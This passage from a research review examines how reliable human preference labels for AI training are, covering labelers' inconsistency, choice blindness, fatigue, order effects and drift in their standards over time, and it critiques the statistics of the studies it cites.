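### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for absent and constructed preferences in two existing datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM people rated AI responses, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median labeler's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

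Neither dataset's rate measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In nearly all the others, the labeler rated two different responses to the same prompt and may have had good reason to score them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. When they applied the same cutoffs to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. That pool probably contains many different responses to the same prompt, which would explain why the rate stayed near 55% whether they required identical prompts or only loosely similar ones.

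In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of these pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asks for a more graphic account of abuse over several days. On these four pairs, labelers rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. The researchers classify those answers as consistent in one analysis but count them among the 240 inconsistent answers in the headline figure.

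The other three pairs each contain nearly the same request in different words, and labelers' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One labeler gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average ratings for these two versions were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording also affected labelers as a group. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software give better evidence of individual inconsistency, because their average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of labelers rated them more than 30 points apart.

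To rule out differences in the material, the researchers then kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and model. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these by hand into four classes.

| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
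| Fault in the measurement | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

The table includes the 44 cases because their ratings differed by at least 15 points. The percentages therefore describe only inconsistent cases and do not measure how many labelers had no opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The classes also depend on the researchers' judgment of what somebody could plausibly care about. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges under "no opinion" because they could think of no preference that would explain the ratings. Elsewhere they describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so some labelers may also have been scoring what came before the exchange.

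Even the labeler who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might make stable choices if he was only using the scale differently each time.

### What happens when researchers remove the inconsistent labelers

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each PluriHarms labeler's ratings varied within themes such as privacy and self-harm. The more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that inconsistency pushes the combined judgment toward permissiveness rather than adding neutral noise.

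The limits of the scale are another possible explanation. A labeler who finds most of the prompts very harmful will rate them near 100, where ratings have little room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 for ratings that average 50, but no higher than 30 for ratings that average 90. Strict labelers can therefore look more consistent than lenient ones even if their opinions fluctuate just as much. The third pair of equivalent prompts fits this explanation. Both were harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, and their average harm rating was 6.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Only 5.0% of labelers rated them more than 30 points apart. Labelers may also have found it easier to agree that these prompts were harmless.

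A labeler who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe prompts on the same theme will also give more varied ratings than one who rates them all at 95. Removing "inconsistent" labelers could therefore remove some of the most careful ones, along with people who sincerely hold more permissive views. Removing the same number of labelers at random would also flip some majorities where the vote is close, so the 18.6% needs to be compared with that baseline before it is attributed to inconsistency.

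It is also unclear whether preference labels would show a similar effect, since a labeler who is equally lenient toward both responses would still choose the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting labelers would improve a reward model.

They also found that a labeler's demographic background, ideology, psychological traits and behavior explained very little of the inconsistency. If that holds for preference labels, developers can't avoid inconsistent labelers by recruiting different kinds of people.

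### Labelers who do not notice a switched choice

In a well-known psychology experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. Many who didn't notice gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from an Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not report the switch in 182 of the 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

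One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this second response as "specific and accurate".

The 91% may overstate how many switches went unnoticed. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the written justification said that the response was not the one the participant had chosen. Some participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, and nine who never objected during the task described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the pairs were probably also close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. A switch is easier to miss when the two responses seem about equally good.

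Still, the experiment shows that people monitor their own choices poorly, since they defended responses they had rejected moments earlier. Developers therefore can't count on catching misclicks by asking labelers to confirm or explain their choices, and a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference.

Participants judged each pair once, and Wu switched the responses only after recording the choice. The experiment therefore doesn't measure self-agreement or drift, and it doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong or unstable. If participants had seen the original pairs again, they might have chosen the same response every time.

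Wu also cites earlier experiments in which researchers secretly switched people's choices between faces, and people's later choices shifted toward the faces they had been led to believe they preferred. If switching AI responses has the same effect, an interface that displays the wrong response could change a labeler's later preferences as well as confuse her at the time. Researchers could test this by showing participants the switched pairs again and comparing their new choices with those on pairs that had not been switched.

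## Fatigue and other changes within a session

Labelers often judge dozens of items in one sitting, and how they judge can change as they go. Some of these changes make the labels less consistent without favoring any kind of response. Others shift most labelers' judgments in the same direction, which biases the labels.

### How time on task can change a choice

A tired labeler may stop reading some of the pairs. Suppose she would pick response A 80% of the time when she pays attention, but late in the session she leaves one pair in five unread. If she guesses on those pairs, her chance of picking A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. Guessing moves every preference toward 50%, so it only adds random error.

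If she picks the longer response instead of guessing, her chance of picking A is 84% when A is longer and 64% when B is longer. This error consistently favors longer responses, and if her colleagues make it too, it won't show up in agreement figures. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgments with rubric scoring, cites earlier evidence that people's preferences can favor longer texts. A labeler may have this bias from the first pair, so only an increase during the session would suggest fatigue.

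Labelers who pick the first response or repeat their last answer out of habit are choosing by position on the screen. If the interface randomizes the positions of the responses, these habits add random error, just as guessing does. But if a developer always shows the new model's response first, the habit of picking the first response favors the new model.

Repeating the last answer also produces long runs of the same side, but such runs occur by chance too. If each side wins half the time at random, the average run is two choices long and one run in 16 reaches five or more. Even a labeler who judges 200 pairs carefully will have about six runs of five or more.

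An item can influence the answer to the next one in several ways. *Contrast* makes a response look worse when it follows a good one. *Assimilation* keeps a score too close to the previous one, because the labeler starts from that score and doesn't adjust enough. The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that after several answers of one kind, the other kind is due. Contrast and assimilation should each partly cancel in a choice between two responses, for the same reason that severity does, but the gambler's fallacy doesn't, since it makes a labeler switch sides too often.

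| Change | Effect on preference labels | Trace in answers | Likely trace in timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Random error | Self-agreement falls | Shorter times |
| Picking the longer response | Pushes toward length | Longer responses win more often | Shorter times, less related to text length |
| Picking the first response | Random error if positions are random | One side wins more often | Shorter times |
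| Repeating the last answer | Random error if positions are random | Long runs of one side | Shorter times |
| Influence of the preceding item | Random error if each labeler has a different order | Consecutive answers are correlated | None |

### Order effects in other labeling tasks

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analyzed labels from 908 people in the United States who each judged whether 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Labelers were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were in random order, so the later ones should have been as offensive, on average, as the earlier ones.

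The researchers used five versions of the questionnaire and found a statistically significant decline in five of the ten combinations of version and label. The other five results are weak evidence against an effect, because all ten slopes were negative and each test used only a fifth of the data. Even if every version had the same slope as the overall decline, four or five of the tests would still be expected to miss significance (author's own arithmetic).

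Guessing doesn't seem to explain the decline. Labelers called about 30% of the tweets hateful, and guessing between yes and no would have raised that share toward 50%, but the share fell. Labelers may have started to answer "no" by default, or the offensive tweets they had already read may have made later ones seem milder. Beck and colleagues favor fatigue or boredom but acknowledge that they can't identify the cause from their data, partly because everyone who labeled the same batch saw the tweets in the same order.

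In preference labeling, growing less sensitive to insults would affect a labeler's choice only where one response is ruder than the other.

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether one answer influences the next. One task resembled preference labeling in that workers chose between two options. They read two sentences about events and chose which event happened first. The more accurate workers were less likely to repeat their previous answer, even after the researchers accounted for the correct answers. The effect would lower a 50% chance of repeating an answer to about 36%. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it would lower the chance only to about 46%.

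The effect on event order did not appear in the full sample, which included workers who gave the same answer throughout. Some people repeated answers too often and others too rarely, so the average showed neither tendency.

In ratings of machine translations, the previous item had the opposite effect. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' ratings reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues found no significant influence in ratings of the emotions in news headlines once they excluded workers whose ratings often differed from the experts'. In that task, workers rated six other qualities between two ratings of the same emotion.

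The influence of one translation rating on the next also shrank during the task. Among the better workers, its coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third. Fatigue would more likely have made it grow. The researchers think workers were still learning to use the scale at the beginning. If so, early labels can be worse than later ones.

Labelers sometimes notice these influences themselves. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a labeler who felt that, after several very subjective texts in a row, she gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than she otherwise might have. This is an example of contrast, but one person's impression doesn't establish the size of the effect.

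### Three labelers over ten weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change than Beck or Mathur did. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They completed a training round and then seven batches of 500 tweets between March and May. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Because this decline happened over about ten weeks, it doesn't measure fatigue within one session, though the researchers think fatigue probably contributed.

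Their main evidence for fatigue is that the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase in two of the three students. The researchers call this "autopilot" labeling. However, the final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and labels in these proportions would form runs averaging 1.6 in random order (author's own arithmetic). With only negative and neutral tweets in equal numbers, the average would be 2.0. The runs could therefore have grown because later batches contained fewer positive tweets, rather than because the students were tired.

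The students also worked faster over time, with the median interval between labels falling from about 20 seconds to under 9. But they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement dropped most after their speed had leveled off. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet.

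| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and ideas about borderline cases. The researchers say the three students worked independently, and the software didn't show them one another's labels, but the students could have talked. For 901 tweets, all three gave their labels within a minute of one another, so they must have been going through the same list at nearly the same pace, perhaps in the same room.

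Two details make consultation a serious possibility. First, a kappa of 0.98 means that any two students agreed on about 98% of these tweets, even though the researchers describe the boundary between negative and neutral as ambiguous. Second, agreement dropped by 0.18 as soon as the gap exceeded a minute and was no lower for gaps of several hours. Consultation would produce this kind of sudden drop, whereas a gradual divergence in energy or standards should have lowered agreement gradually. The pattern is uncertain, though, because the second row has only 120 tweets. The study doesn't test for consultation.

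Differences between batches are another explanation. In the first two batches, the average gap between the first and last label was less than a day, while in the seventh it was more than 20 days. Comparing short gaps with long ones therefore largely means comparing early batches with late ones, which differed in other ways too. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and later tweets may have been harder to classify. The researchers found that a tweet's length and the certainty with which software identified its language made almost no difference to agreement, but neither measures how ambiguous the sentiment is. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch could better separate the two explanations.

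If the students did consult one another, having labelers work at the same time would raise agreement without making any one person's judgment more reliable.

### Times and positions in preference labeling

A change in speed is just as hard to interpret when labelers compare responses. In *FARPLS* (2024), participants compared pairs of robot movements and took less and less time per pair. The researchers concluded that participants were becoming familiar with the task and with their own criteria. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) also reports that labeling times dropped early in a session. It compares each person's first 25 tweets with the next 25 and discards the rest, partly because later labels showed possible signs of fatigue.

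A steady pace doesn't prove that a labeler is reading carefully either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), participants compared 60 pairs of stories and rated them on six qualities. The fastest participant took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the researchers accepted these ratings partly because the pace was consistent. But each story was about 500 words long, so reading both in full would have required a speed of more than 550 words per minute, even if the ratings took no time. Most adults read at less than half that speed. The participant may have skimmed throughout the session.

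Labelers also take longer to choose when the responses are longer. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to estimate how strongly labelers prefer one response, on the assumption that close choices take longer. In its data, the median correlation between a labeler's response times and text length was 0.47. A slow answer can therefore be due to a long text, a difficult choice or the labeler taking a break.

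de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what labelers read. They blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse, ten pairs each. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses, which could favor responses that begin well. Because they did this in a task of only ten pairs, skipping isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. Participants who went back to reread a response tended to agree more with others, whereas long reading times went with lower agreement. A rule that discards fast answers could therefore remove easy choices and keep the contested ones.

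The evidence mostly suggests that labelers don't strongly favor the response they see first. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI responses in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two responses swapped. The human verdict stayed the same in more than 90% of cases on average. If labelers had always picked the first response, every verdict would have reversed.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that labelers of an NVIDIA dataset preferred the second response slightly more often than the first, in 41.6% of tasks against 36.5%. They suggest that the second response may have left a fresher impression, or that stronger models may have written it more often. The latter explanation fits their finding that the second response also scored higher more often when labelers rated each response separately, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9%. But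 the same people gave these ratings just before choosing, so a bias toward the later response could have affected both. Neither dataset's overall figure shows whether labelers relied more on position as they grew tired.

Researchers also sometimes invoke fatigue without measuring it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training people to judge by a particular rule failed when they had to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. The researchers suggest that learning so much had tired the participants, who reported that the rule was hard to follow. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that assigning work according to mood and fatigue reduced errors, but she simulated the labelers and programmed them to perform 2% or 4% worse when tired.

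### Distressing work and shared changes in preference

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under prolonged stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many labelers work under these conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

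Labelers' distress could come from earlier work, such as reviewing violent content for a safety project before comparing AI responses. In that case, their preferences should depend on their past assignments. The distress could also come from the comparisons themselves, since some prompts describe abuse or self-harm. Preferences should then shift within a session as distressing prompts become more frequent.

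Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the possible size of the effect with invented numbers. If a fifth of all labels came from people in such a state, and these people were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive response, that response would win 3 percentage points more often overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

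- Labelers prefer unconditionally supportive responses more strongly the longer they have worked with distressing content.
- Models trained on their choices show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
- Models trained with different groups of labelers under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- When users are in distress, affected models spend more of the response validating their feelings and less of it suggesting what to do.
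- On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models more often offer support.

Nobody has tested the hypothesis on preference data. The first prediction is the only one about labelers, and testing it requires records that AI companies and their vendors don't publish. Even with those records, a growing preference for supportive responses could instead reflect experience or a change in the prompts. The other predictions are about trained models, which may sound supportive because their developers wanted them to. The researchers plan a pilot study that would compare three versions of an open model to check whether they can measure the style reliably, but they say the study can't identify the cause of the style.

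The direction of the shift is also uncertain, because psychological strain could just as well make labelers impatient with long emotional replies. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions. They also suggest comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, though these experiments would need ethical review because they could cause further distress.

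## How experience changes a labeler's standards

A labeler's standards can change over weeks of work, even without fatigue. She may get better at spotting errors, or read so many evasive answers that she starts to penalize evasiveness. The responses may improve, so that a flaw she used to overlook now stands out. She may also learn from which of her choices the developer's reviewers send back. These four changes can look alike in the data, because each can lead her to reverse her choice when she sees a pair again.

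| Change | Example | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | She starts running the code before choosing between two programs | Her later choices match an independent check more often |
| Revising criteria | She decides that an evasive answer is worse than a blunt one | Her choices change after she meets a new kind of fault, though bad responses are no more or less common |
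| Adjusting to the mix | A curt reply seems rude to her once insults have become rare | Her choices on fixed pairs change with the mix and change back when the old mix returns |
| Adapting to feedback or pay | She picks longer responses because reviewers rejected her short ones | Labelers who receive different feedback at random drift apart |

Learning makes the labels better. Whether the other changes do depends on what the developer wants to measure.

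Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than preference labeling. In the closest study, people approved or rejected single AI outputs. In other studies, people labeled dialogues and images or sorted dots, faces and blood cells, and these results are only analogies for what happens when people compare responses.

### Learning can make early and late labels disagree

Suppose that in some pairs the better-written answer has a mistake in its last line. At first a labeler doesn't read that far, so she picks the faulty answer 90% of the time. A month later she has learned to read to the end and picks the correct answer 90% of the time. If she saw such pairs twice within either month, she would repeat her choice on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If she saw them once in each month, she would repeat it on only 18% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). A developer who screens labelers by self-agreement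 between months would reject her because her choices changed, even though they became more accurate.

Learning lowers a labeler's agreement with her own earlier labels only if her early mistakes follow a habit. If she simply guessed between two responses at first, her later labels would match those guesses half of the time whether or not she learned.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) compared the same people's labels before and after a long annotation project. The 25 participants read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, that person used. Ten participants were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each participant labeled 30 dialogues in one week, then about 175 others in two weeks, and then the first 30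 again from scratch.

On average, participants kept 65% of their original technique labels. The total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 in the first round and 1,816 in the repeat), so participants were mostly replacing labels rather than adding more. They kept 74.5% of the "flattery" labels but only 40.8% of the labels for "liking", a vaguer category. Several times they replaced "gratitude" with the more specific "give to take".

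The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, in a version that gives partial credit when two sets of techniques overlap.

| Group | Between labelers, first round | Between labelers, repeat round | Each labeler with their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |

Participants changed about a third of their labels, but agreement between them rose by 0.008, which could easily be chance. If they had all been learning the same correct way to label, agreement should have risen clearly. The experts came to agree slightly more with one another and the non-experts didn't, so the case for shared learning is stronger for the experts.

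Markiewicz and colleagues tested label quality directly by teaching language models the task with either the early or the late labels, then comparing the models' answers with labels from the middle of the project. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with 30 early-labeled examples in its prompt and 0.536 with 30 late-labeled ones. With three examples, the difference was only 0.001. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, scored 0.007 higher when fine-tuned on the late labels than on the early ones.

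These gains may reflect a change of standard rather than better labels. The same 25 people produced the early, late and test labels. They made the early labels before a session in which the organizers answered questions about the first round, and the late and test labels after it. If the session or the first week's practice had merely moved everyone to a different standard, the late labels would still have matched the test labels better. An outside panel could test whether the late labels were better by judging early and late labels without knowing which were which.

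Participants felt more competent and more certain by the end. They also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, although they had seen the repeated dialogues before. But they also reported a heavier workload and rated their own performance lower. The researchers interpreted this as a stage of learning at which people become aware of their mistakes, but tiredness could also explain these answers.

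### Criteria that labelers discover while judging

People often can't say what makes a response bad until they have seen bad responses. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners graded its outputs thumbs up or thumbs down, and software used the grades to choose among possible checks.

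Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could list Nike when the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, a question this participant had not considered before grading.

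The researchers call this criteria drift. They doubt it would have stopped if participants had graded for longer, because the criteria depended on what the model produced, and a different model makes different mistakes. If they are right, developers should expect labelers' standards to shift whenever the model writing the responses changes. But each person used the software for 40 minutes at most, and the study didn't measure how many grades would have changed. The participants were also there to design criteria, which encourages revision more than following fixed instructions does.

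One participant said on two occasions that they had given a thumbs down only to be consistent with their earlier grades, and that the output wasn't actually bad. Repeat items would not reveal this kind of change, because a labeler who remembers her old rule and applies it keeps her self-agreement high even though her labels no longer reflect what she thinks.

Teachers face the same problem when they mark assignments. According to earlier research cited in *Who Validates the Validators?*, instructors often update their grading rubrics as they discover common errors. The paper recommends that people who grade AI outputs likewise go back over their earlier grades. A labeler who delivers her choices in weekly batches can't do this unless the developer returns the old pairs to her.

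An examiner can also become stricter without changing the rubric, so that an essay worth a 7 in May gets a 6 in June. Statistical models can estimate such changes in severity from the marks. When a labeler compares two responses, becoming equally strict toward both doesn't change which one she prefers, but a new rubric can. If she starts to penalize evasiveness and only one response is evasive, she may switch to the other.

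A person's standards can change even if they knew the criteria from the start. The expert who read three Sumerian myths for Shvets had invented the seven labels, yet often labeled the same text differently from one reading to the next. In two of the myths, the expert used much the same sequence of labels each time but tended to start a given label one stretch of text earlier or later. In *Inanna's Descent* this happened 30 times, against 12 expected by chance. The expert was apparently moving the border between neighboring categories rather than choosing labels at random. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, so it needs checking on new readings. Three readings by one person also can't show whether the border was moving in one direction or back and forth.

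### When bad responses become rare

As a model improves, labelers see fewer insults, falsehoods and refusals. Psychologists have studied how such a change affects simpler judgments. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be. Participants who saw a constant mix did not change their judgments in this way.

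The researchers found the same shift when people judged whether faces were threatening. They also had people act as an ethics board and review 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, the shift persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent and paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

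Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss range-frequency theory as a possible explanation. The theory assumes that people judge an item partly by its position between the most extreme items they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items. Suppose a labeler scores the rudeness of responses from 1 to 10. While the scores are spread evenly, a response at 5 is ordinary. Once nearly all the responses lie between 1 and 4, the same response is ruder than almost everything around it, and she may start to call it rude. The theory implies that adding a few more extreme items should weaken the shift, and Albrecht and Spektor cite a later experiment by Levari in which it did. They also point out that the shift isn't universal. In studies of body size, for instance, it appeared when people judged women's bodies but not men's.

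A labeler who compares two responses applies her new standard to both, so the shift often won't change her choice. But it can if she treats one category, such as rudeness, as decisive. Suppose she rejects any response she considers rude, and is comparing A, which is useful but curt, with B, which is polite but vague. While insults are common, A seems polite enough to her, and she picks it because it is useful. Once insults are rare, she considers A rude and picks B. Researchers could test this by giving the same pairs to labelers who had just seen many insulting responses and to others who had seen few.

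Even the direction of the shift depends on whether people learn if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot experiments with a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and so miss more of them. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed its standard significantly.

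A tendency to balance misses and false alarms could explain the effect of feedback. If 50 of 100 cells are abnormal, someone who classifies 80% of each kind correctly will miss 10 abnormal cells and raise 10 false alarms. If only 20 are abnormal, she will miss 4 and raise 16 false alarms. Most of the errors she learns about from feedback are then false alarms, and she corrects for them by calling fewer cells abnormal.

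The new standard can persist after the feedback stops. People who had first judged cells with feedback were still reluctant to call cells abnormal in the next block of trials, even though they no longer received feedback and abnormal cells were common again. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same carryover in a large online study of skin lesions. These experiments changed the mix of cases within a single session. A developer's mix of items changes over weeks, so labelers may have time to adjust in ways the experiments couldn't show.

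### Feedback and pay rules

Feedback on judgments of blood cells can rely on expert diagnoses, but judgments of real cases often lack such a standard. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that security staff would not need to check identity documents if someone already knew the right answer. When a reviewer corrects a preference label, the labeler may learn of a factual error, or only that the reviewer has different tastes. If she then starts to choose as the reviewer would, they agree more often, but the developer no longer learns what she prefers. Pay that depends on agreement with colleagues would give her a similar reason to pick what she expects them to pick.

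Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, tested whether pay rules change how carefully people work. They hired 1,134 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether short phrases correctly described parts of images. The researchers mixed in hidden questions with known answers and calculated each worker's accuracy on the latest 30 of these. Some workers had to keep their accuracy above 96%, while others needed only 70%. The researchers rejected work from anyone below the minimum unless that person answered every hidden question in the current task correctly. Half of the workers could see their accuracy and the minimum.

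Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and neither the limit nor its visibility made a significant difference. Workers didn't relax under the low limit or improve much under the high one. Of the 267 workers who faced the visible 96% limit, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it. This group had the highest average accuracy, but the departures could explain that even if nobody tried harder.

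The hidden questions were deliberately easy, such as whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. They measured attention, and most workers had little room to improve. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether pay rules change people's standards in close cases, where a labeler can't easily tell which answer will get her paid.

### Steady accuracy over months

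Hata and colleagues also analyzed millions of labels that workers had produced over three to nine months. The workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or verified the questions and answers. For each worker who had completed at least 100 tasks, the researchers compared accuracy at the start and end of the worker's time on the task.

| Task | Workers in the analysis | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
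|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 (25%) | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 (6%) | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 (5%) | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by about three percentage points on average, with some improving and others declining. They took about 25% less time per verification by the end, so experience made them faster but not more accurate. Their first five question-and-answer writing tasks predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 points on average.

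In the dialogues, by contrast, people changed a third of their labels within weeks. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. Whether a zebra in a picture has stripes has a clear answer, and people have little to learn about it after the first few images. Identifying which technique a manipulative speaker is using depends on where the labeler draws the line between similar categories. Many preference labels, especially those about tone or helpfulness, seem closer to the dialogue labels.

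The table leaves out workers who got worse early and left before their hundredth task. The experiment on pay rules suggests that such departures are common when workers expect rejection. Among those who stayed, a small group began to write repetitive sentences that fit almost any image. Other workers still accepted these sentences as true, so the accuracy scores didn't show that the group's standards had fallen.

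Hata and colleagues' measure of accuracy could also hide a change in standards, because they counted an answer as correct if a majority of workers supported it. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer formal responses to casual ones in January, and by June 80% prefer the casual ones. The average labeler agrees with the majority 80% of the time in both months, and any two labelers still agree on 68% of pairs. A developer who tracks only these figures would miss the change.

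The researchers have good evidence against a large shift of this kind in the image tasks. Six months after the original collection, they gave 15,000 descriptions and answers to new workers, and the majority verdict was the same in 99.3% of cases. A developer could do the same with preference pairs, though a changed verdict might only mean that the new labelers have different tastes.

In another large dataset, workers' accuracy did vary over time. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents six million labels that 2,413 workers gave over about six months on a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. In a typical task, workers looked at three pictures of gestures and chose the one that differed most from the others. The platform released the tasks in sets, and a worker's accuracy on a set sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more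 than 50 percentage points.

Some of this variation has causes other than drift. The sets involved different skills, such as comparing gestures and comparing facial expressions, and a worker may be good at one and poor at the other. Chance also matters when someone answers only a few questions in a set. A worker who is right 80% of the time has a 1 in 25 chance of getting two questions both wrong, which would look like a fall in accuracy from 80% to zero.

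The researchers examined two workers with more than 50,000 labels each and found that each worker's accuracy tended to be similar in consecutive sets. The workers' abilities may have changed gradually, or the platform may have released similar sets one after another. Comparing each worker's results only on sets that need the same skill, and only where the worker answered many questions, would remove most of the differences unrelated to time. The correct answers came partly from experts and partly from combining workers' labels, so a shift shared by all the workers could still go unnoticed where no expert had checked the answer.

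## How and why labelers differ from one another

A labeler whose standards never change can still disagree with her colleagues. Researchers measure agreement between labelers far more often than a labeler's agreement with herself, because they only need two people to judge the same pair once.

### Agreement rates in preference datasets

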